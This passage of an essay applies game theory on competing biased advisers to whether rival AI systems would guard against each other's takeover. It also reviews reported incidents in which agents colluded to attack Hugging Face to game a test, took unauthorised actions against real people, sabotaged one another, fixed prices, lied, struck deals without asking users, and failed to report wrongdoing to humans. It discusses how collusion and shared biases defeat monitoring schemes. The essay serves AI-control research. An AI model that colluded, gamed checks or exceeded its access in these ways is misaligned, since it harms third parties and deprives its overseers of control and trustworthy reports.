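*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two experts one after the other. If both experts are biased in the same direction, the decision maker never gains by consulting both, roughly because the second has no reason to correct the first's exaggeration. Consulting both always helps if their biases are opposite. Even then, two reports in sequence can't reveal the whole truth, but a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may.

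The result for experts biased in the same direction depends on their speaking in turn. Suppose A wants 3 hours too many, B wants 5 too many, and they report at the same time. H can then adopt the lower number. If the true number is 10 and B reports it, A gains nothing by reporting 13, because H ignores the higher number, and reporting 9 would move the decision further from what A wants. The same holds for B, so both tell the truth. But if they agree beforehand to report 13, both do better, and neither gains by breaking the agreement. Battaglini (1999) points out this weakness in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*.

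If A wants 3 hours too many and B wants 3 too few, H can't just take the lower number. H can still deter lies by responding to suspicious disagreements with an extreme decision, if the range of possible answers is wide compared with the biases. Battaglini shows that this fails if the experts occasionally make honest mistakes. H must then expect some disagreement and respond with a compromise, which a liar can shift by exaggerating slightly.

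### Two questions at once

H does better if the decision has two parts. Suppose H is choosing how much network access and how much memory to give a new system. A wants 3 units more network access than H does but is unbiased about memory, while B wants 3 units more memory than H does but is unbiased about network access. H can ask B about network access and A about memory. Each system then controls only the part of the decision on which it agrees with H, so each tells the truth.

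Battaglini (2002) proved that two experts can almost always reveal everything, even if their biases don't divide so neatly and their conflict with the decision maker, H, is arbitrarily large. For each expert, H finds a combination of the two questions on which H and that expert agree, and listens to the expert only about that combination. This fails only if the two biases lie on a single line, because H then learns about the same combination twice.

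The systems could still help each other. Suppose each one's loss is the squared distance between the decision and what it wants. If both are honest, each loses 9. If each overstates its figure by 1.5 as a favour to the other, each loses only 4.5. But a system that accepts the favour without returning it loses just 2.25, while the other loses 11.25. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round neither does the favour. Battaglini therefore calls the method collusion-proof, though only for experts who can't make binding agreements. In repeated play, the earlier formula implies that A and B can keep up the favours if the chance that they meet again is at least one third.

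The method can also fail when H's options are limited. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) describes a policymaker dividing a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education and a right-wing one wants too much for the military, so the policymaker asks each how much to spend on the other's favourite. If the two recommendations add up to more than the whole budget, at least one analyst has lied, but the policymaker doesn't know who and still has to choose a budget.

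Ambrus and Takahashi show that full honesty is possible if the biases are small compared with the range of options, but impossible if they are large and don't point in similar directions. A wish to control the world is about as large as a bias can get. Some information may still get through, because under mild conditions even very large biases block all of it only if they point in exactly opposite directions.

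*Eliciting information from a committee* (Zapechelnyuk, 2013) considers experts who do collude. Under fairly general conditions, the decision maker can get the whole truth from them if and only if no other outcome would be better for one expert without being worse for another.

Exactly opposite biases pass this test. If A wants 3 hours too many and B wants 3 too few, any move away from 10 makes one of them worse off. The example with network access and memory fails the test, because both systems gain if H grants 1.5 units too much of each. With squared losses, any two experts whose biases suit Battaglini's method both prefer some other outcome to the one that is best for H. H can therefore use the method on them only while H can keep them from making a deal.

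### A market of misaligned advisers

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to any number of AI systems. They ask when a user who consults several misaligned systems can do as well as a user with one perfectly aligned system.

The answer depends on whether some weighted mix of the systems' values comes close to the user's own. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let U₁, U₂ and so on be its value to each system. There must be weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative, and a constant c such that

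|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every set of facts. The constant doesn't matter because adding the same amount to every option leaves their order unchanged. The error ε measures how badly the best mix fits. The weights can't be negative because a system with a negative weight would count as an adviser who wants the reverse of what it really wants.

In one of their examples, a doctor consults medical AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's objective rewards both the patient's recovery and prescriptions of its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two companies, and each system adds 0.4 to the value of its sponsor's drug. Averaging the two adds 0.2 to the value of each drug, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

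Collina and colleagues prove three main results. All of them describe Nash equilibria among the AI systems, or among the companies that build them.

- If a perfectly aligned system could teach the user which action is best, a user with misaligned competitors loses at most 2ε compared with having that aligned system.
- If an aligned system could teach the user only roughly how good each action is, the user can still do nearly as well. The user has to report beliefs honestly and usually, but not always, choose the action that looks best. This keeps small errors of estimation from causing large changes in behaviour.
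- If the user tests every system and then relies only on the best one, the loss is again at most 2ε, however much or little an aligned system could have taught the user.

Suppose the systems settle on behaviour that leaves the user worse off than an aligned system would. Any one of them could switch to being as helpful as possible, and the result would be the same whichever one switched. Because the weighted mix of their values matches the user's values, a switch that helps the user also raises the mix. At least one system must therefore gain by switching, so the original behaviour wasn't an equilibrium. The user doesn't need to know the weights, which are used only in the proof.

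For their biases to cancel out, the systems need to take each other into account. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose values add up exactly to the judge's. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and a correct verdict is worth 2 to the judge and a wrong one 1. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the defence passes off half of the guilty clients as innocent. The judge then gets 5/3 on average, the same as by convicting everyone. If the lawyers competed, the judge would get the full 2.

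### Can a mix match human values?

Collina and colleagues tested whether such a mix exists. In one experiment, they wrote 100 versions of a prompt asking a language model to judge like an ordinary person with common sense. The resulting simulated personas rated 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted mix had a squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single persona. For film ratings, the reduction was 71–75%, depending on how the weights were constrained. A simple average was much less accurate than the weighted mix, and for films it was also less accurate than the best single persona.

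The ethics result is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4.1 mini played both the personas and the "human" they were meant to match. Any bias in that model would affect both sides, so the test couldn't detect a bias that all the personas shared. The film experiment avoids this problem by using real people's average ratings.

In another test with real people, Collina and colleagues compared individual Americans' answers to opinion poll questions with those of nine language models. On the four sets of questions they report, the best weighted mix of the models matched people's answers more closely than the best single model did, and the mix's error generally fell as they added models.

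They also simulated the version of the game in which the user picks one system, with up to six systems competing. The user never did worse than the theory predicts. Adding a second system usually helped the user significantly, which is encouraging for an H that has only A and B. But no experiment included a system that wanted power over its user.

A good mix could also come from errors that cancel by chance. If developers aim every system at the user's values and miss in independent directions, the average of many systems should be close to those values. By Collina and colleagues' formula, 415 systems are enough to guarantee this with ten actions, ten possible sets of facts, an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence. A developer might need fewer in practice, but two are clearly too few to rely on chance. If the systems' errors have something in common, averaging more systems doesn't remove the shared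 part.

### The part that doesn't cancel

The biases cancel in the drug example because every option is some company's drug. Suppose instead that the best treatment is rest, worth 0.7 to the patient, while either drug is worth 0.6. Each AI system values its sponsor's drug at 1.0, rest at 0.7 and the competitor's drug at 0.6. Both would rather the doctor toss a coin between the drugs, which is worth 0.8 on average to each system, than let the patient rest. Their shared bias toward prescribing a drug remains even though their preferences for different drugs cancel.

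We can separate these two parts for any pair of systems. Write H's values as u, and let d be the opposed bias and s the shared bias:

A = u + d + s

B = u − d + s

If A gets weight w and B gets weight 1 − w, the mix is

u + (2w − 1)d + s

Equal weights remove d completely, but changing the weights can't reduce s, which isn't multiplied by w, unless s points along d. For example, if A wants 4 hours too many and B wants 2 too few, equal weights leave an error of 1 hour, but giving A a third of the weight and B two thirds brings the error to zero. Unequal weights can therefore cancel opposite biases of different strengths, but they can't remove a shared wish for something else.

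A wish to take over is mostly a shared bias. The table uses the earlier case in which each system cares only about ruling, and gives H a value of 1 for human control.

| Outcome | A | B | Equal mix | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rules | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B rules | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Humans stay in control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here, the opposed bias adds 0.5 to A's value when A rules and subtracts 0.5 when B does. The shared bias adds 0.5 to either takeover and subtracts 1 from human control, which is why both systems preferred a coin toss over which of them rules to human control. With the best constant, the equal mix has an ε of 0.75, so the theorems limit H's loss to 1.5. But H can lose at most 1, so that limit guarantees nothing.

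The result changes if each system cares mainly about preventing the other's rule. Suppose B's rule is three times as bad for A as A's own rule is good, and vice versa. The equal mix then assigns −1 to either takeover and 0 to human control, which matches H's values apart from the constant. The mix favours human control whenever each system dislikes the other's rule more than it wants its own. Under the same condition, A would report a plot even without a reward.

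For most pairs, then, competition should help H with questions that divide the two systems, such as whether A's project deserves more computing power than B's. It should help much less with questions where they want the same thing, such as whether AI systems in general need less supervision.

### Adding a third system

More systems like A and B don't help with the shared bias, because each brings its own s. Suppose instead that H adds a third system, C, which has no wish for any AI system to rule but has some other bias, e. If A and B split a weight of w equally and C gets the rest, the mix is

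u + ws + (1 − w)e

H can make the shared bias as small as it likes by giving C more weight, but this leaves more of C's own bias, e. That may be a good trade. For example, if e is a preference for chips from C's developer, H might waste some money but would stay in control. Adding a fourth system that prefers a competitor's chips could also cancel e.

C could also have the opposite bias. If C were overcautious and opposed AI power as strongly as A and B want it, its values would be u − s, and giving it half the total weight would remove the shared bias entirely.

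When A and B both recommend the faulty update that would let them out, neither gains by telling H the truth. C gains by exposing the fault, because it prefers human control. H doesn't have to know beforehand which system is C, as long as H can recognise the better advice. But H's protection here comes from C rather than from the rivalry between A and B, and A and B may offer C something it wants in exchange for its silence.

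### Rewards that depend on the gap

H may also be able to make opposite biases cancel by choosing the rewards. Bergemann and colleagues, whose peer scoring rewarded a report for predicting another system's report, also study systems that act instead of just giving advice. H wants both A and B to choose the number θ, which they know and H doesn't. A wants to choose θ plus a bias, b₁, and B wants to choose θ plus b₂. H doesn't know either bias, but does know that the pair (b₁, b₂) lies on a particular downward-sloping curve through the origin. So if A's bias is positive, B's is negative, and b₁ determines b₂.

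Under ordinary rewards, each system would follow its own bias. Bergemann and colleagues instead couple the rewards, so that each system's reward depends on the gap between the two actions. In the simplest case, B's bias is always equal and opposite to A's, and their formula becomes a penalty for disagreement:

reward = −½(1/η − 1) × gap²

H chooses η, which is a positive number, and for η below 1, a smaller η means a harsher penalty. If A's bias is 3 and B's is −3, each system ends up 3 away from θ under ordinary rewards. With η = 0.1, A chooses θ + 0.3 and B chooses θ − 0.3. With η = 0.01, each error is 0.03.

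A penalty for disagreement would not be enough if the biases differed in size, because the systems would then meet at the wrong number. This is where H needs the curve. In equilibrium, the gap between the actions is η times the gap between the biases, and each gap between biases occurs at only one point on the curve. The reward formula can therefore correct for both biases without H ever asking about them. Bergemann and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one equilibrium, in which H's loss is

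½η²(b₂ − b₁)²

This shrinks to zero as η does.

The method doesn't remove a bias that both systems share. Suppose H assumes equal and opposite biases, but both systems also want to go 2 too high, so their real biases are 5 and −1. The gap between the biases is 6, the same as for 3 and −3, so the rewards can't distinguish the two cases. With η = 0.1, A chooses θ + 2.3 and B chooses θ + 1.7. The choices are close to each other, but both are about 2 too high. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't achieve the ideal result if the biases can lie anywhere, and they leave open how best to couple rewards in that case.

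### When H no longer decides

All these results assume that humans keep the powers a takeover would remove. In the models of advice, a lie matters only if it changes H's decision, but a system that can install the faulty update on its own doesn't need to persuade anyone. Coupled rewards, like the earlier rewards for informing, work only while H controls them.

The theorems about competing advisers also assume that each system commits to a fixed way of responding, which the user knows before relying on it. Collina and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for current models with fixed weights, but less so for agents that change over time. The assumption also fails if A behaves well only while H is testing it.

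The proofs also consider only one system changing its behaviour at a time. This matters little if the biases are exactly opposite, because A and B then have nothing to gain by changing together. If they share a bias, both could gain by doing so, and the theorems don't rule that out.

Even the favourable case, in which A and B each fear the other's rule, depends on H making the final choice. Once A and B can act for themselves, that fear can make a takeover more likely, as it did in the earlier contest.

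## What do current AI models do when they meet each other?

No AI system is known to have tried to take over the world, so evidence on how A and B might treat each other comes from models with smaller goals. Most of it dates from 2026, when developers were running large numbers of agents (models that work through long tasks with little supervision) at once. These agents were trying to pass a test, finish a programming job or make money.

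### An alliance over a test

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a security test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a short piece of secret data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

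Agents that were stuck looked for another way to pass, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used. One left a note there asking for ideas. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

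Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents took part over five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained access to parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

The models mostly wanted information from Hugging Face about how the test was graded. They had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail any model that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the models could have passed by handing in the flags.

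The agents organised themselves quickly. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. Agents made rules about who could change shared files and who could veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that readers could check the sender.

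The agents needed much less assurance to trust each other than the theory of collusion would suggest. They didn't inspect each other's code and rarely made explicit trades. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, even though an agent stops running after its test and can't receive a favour in return. Many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. Others hesitated, then gave in to pressure from the group.

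More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and had an AI model sort their reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had little time to check the sorting.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
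| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI blames impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the influence of messages from other agents. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks the habit spread to unapproved channels. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May. Some of the notes helped them score better, so training reinforced the practice.

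Christiano's argument that training breaks up pacts holds only if betraying a pact scores higher than keeping it. In OpenAI's training, sharing information could raise an agent's score, and nothing suggests that reporting the sharing would have done so, in which case training favours collusion.

The incident also shows how easily humans can miss a warning. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using the software store as a message board, but decided the test could continue. When the store broke down in early July, OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, but agents had a new board running about two days later. OpenAI detected the later activity on July 19, more than three weeks after the first alert. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence (2026), calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the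 last.

### Notes for the next agent

A smaller case came to light at the UK AI Security Institute the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security challenge by seven models. The models had internet access, and the developers' security filters were turned off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

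In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. Erasing the memories of A and B between tasks would therefore do little if they can leave notes somewhere H doesn't erase.

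AISI is cautious about what the case means. Some of the agents had faulty instructions that led them to think the challenge had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI also can't tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

### How much does working together help?

The earlier calculation assumed a colluding pair would succeed five times as often as one system alone. Wijk and colleagues think the OpenAI agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached even with much more time. One reason is that an agent could sacrifice its own test to learn something for the others.

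Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared AI agents that cooperated with agents that worked alone. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Other agents worked alone, each on an assigned section of code. With the model Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the cooperating agents processed about four times as much text and could search anywhere in the code. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the code that both groups had searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

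The groups had only 12 flaws in common, so cooperation seems to have changed where the agents looked more than how productive they were. Anderson argues that cooperation should help more in a real attack, because many agents can act before the defenders respond, and one agent can prompt another to look for the missing piece of a plan. The colluding pair's chance of success, q, is therefore very uncertain.

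### Fixing prices

Sellers that collude are a closer match for A and B, because they are rivals. Anthropic set up markets in which three to eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. In this kind of market, called Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so prices should fall almost to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

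The earlier formula for repeated play shows why this is possible. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole market once, while a seller that keeps to the shared price gets 1/n of it every round, where n is the number of sellers. If undercutting ends the arrangement for good, collusion pays when the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. The sellers can collude without talking, as long as each can see what the others charge. So blocking messages between A and B may not prevent collusion if B is guarding A, because a guard has to see what A does.

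Anthropic saw the opposite result in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could talk. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. Anthropic's explanation is that copies of a model tend to act alike. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a piece of work.

### Three copies and one server

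Anthropic also tested what happens when agents have incompatible instructions. It put three copies of the same Claude model to work on one program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials per model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They locked each other out of accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and planted harmful code that looked like another agent's work. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce. The agents worked out that the others simply had different instructions, and in many of these trials they apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

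The more capable models weren't always gentler at the start. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the others out first, but in some trials they later restored their access and agreed to a truce.

The OpenAI agents were also nearly all copies of one model, yet they cooperated, seemingly because they had the same problem to solve, while these three had conflicting instructions. So being copies doesn't guarantee an alliance. H could perhaps keep copies of A from colluding by giving them opposed tasks, but only if the copies cared more about those tasks than about whatever goals they share.

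In several trials, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament to see whose version ran best. One agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and gave up on their users' instructions. The agents made this deal without asking their users.

### Cartels at the vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has them run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete by running machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average when operating alone, and formed a price-fixing cartel when it had competitors. The setting encouraged ruthlessness. According to the online summary *Andon Labs*, the instructions in a test of Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down underperforming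 agents.

Claude also lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviour then disappeared.

The testers' own report, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, found none of the deception or power-seeking seen in recent Claude models, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less than earlier models did. It also did much worse in business, falling for fraudulent suppliers and losing to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena. We can't be sure how much of the change came from the missing training, because Anthropic says Opus 4.8 has much lower rates of misaligned behaviour than Opus 4.7 in general.

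If Anthropic's explanation is right, it is a problem for H. B has to be suspicious of A to be a good guard, but training Claude to resist hostile agents seems to have made Claude more hostile too. The model without that training was more honest but easier for others to cheat.

The improvement didn't last. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a later Claude model planned to make a competitor dependent on its supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. It was the only model to propose price-fixing in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

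Claude Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing might be illegal, then moved towards it anyway, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also broke 11 truces across all the runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Evidently, a system's willingness to collude doesn't mean its partners can trust it, which is some comfort to H. But a seller normally breaks a truce to take customers from its rivals, and it can do that without telling anyone in authority that the truce existed.

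### Who told the humans?

None of the 1,200 OpenAI agents is known to have reported the others. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job. Others saw no way to reach a human and didn't look for one. A few took their concerns to the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

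Agents sometimes refused to take part in harmful actions or stopped each other from taking them, but this never got a human involved. One agent refused to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious, but it didn't report it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed.

If 1,200 agents had decided independently, zero reports would suggest that each had less than about a 0.25% chance of reporting. But about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is closer to one or two decisions repeated many times, so we can infer little from it about what a different model would do. Anderson adds that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Agents more likely to object may never have seen it.

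Anderson, writing on the day the investigation came out, also knew of no agent that had tried to report or stop the group. But the investigation covered events only up to July 13, and more agents found the board after that. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the searching, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

GPT-5.6 Sol's work as an investigator is also evidence, because it had the job H would give to B. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The reviewer's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk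 and colleagues saw no specific sign that either reviewer was lying. B could be a poor guard in the same way, by adopting A's point of view.

Models seem to do better when they check one action at a time. In OpenAI's review system, a second model examines requests for special permissions before they go through. In preliminary tests on records of the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. The reviewer had to give a verdict, while an agent on the message board had to decide to look for a human and speak up. H should therefore ask B directly about A's actions instead of waiting for B to volunteer information.

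An informer also has to notice that something is wrong. In another Anthropic experiment, a model made decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable, but it could compare their reports. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

An agent with decisive evidence against a popular plan may never mention it, or may fail to persuade the others. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, while groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%.

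The clearest appeals to humans came from the agents that had fought over the server. This gives some support to the view that rivals check each other, since a rival gives an agent a reason to complain. But those appeals were for a ruling on conflicting instructions, and the agents had usually sabotaged each other first. For the check to work, H would also have to act on the complaints. TechRepublic warns that an agent with a hard profit target and a weak way to raise concerns may learn that complaining changes nothing.

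### From a test score to a takeover

The 90% rate at which agents joined the Hugging Face attack is a poor estimate of c, the chance that A and B collude, because those agents weren't rivals. If one of them passed the test, the others lost nothing, so they had good reason to share what they knew and little reason to betray each other. A and B would each rather rule alone. The sellers are more like A and B, because they compete with each other but can all gain at the customers' expense. They formed pacts easily, some of which also broke easily.

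There is little evidence on different models working together. The Hugging Face attack involved two models, but both came from OpenAI and one did nearly all the work. The vending-machine contests set models from different companies against each other, but only over simulated money. There is no known case of models from different developers jointly attacking the people in charge of them, which is what H would most like to know about before choosing B.

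Many of the agents were also doing what their instructions encouraged. The sellers had to maximise profit, and the security tests rewarded breaking in. Better instructions can therefore help a lot. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software its customers get. But new instructions may change only how A and B behave while H is watching.

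The OpenAI agents tried hard to fool the automated grader but seldom tried to hide from people, and they were so active that they broke the software store. Systems that wanted to take over would have good reason to draw less attention. Humans are also most likely to discover groups that draw attention, so the known cases may not be typical.

Anderson expects groups of agents to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a modest goal seldom needs help. The Hugging Face group is mixed evidence. It used hundreds of agents to attack another company, but its goal was still to pass a test.

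The finding that carries over best to A and B is that OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart and failed, even though they had much less to gain from talking than A and B would. Limiting messages between A and B, questioning isolated copies, and scoring the systems by comparing their separate reports all depend on H controlling when the two can talk.
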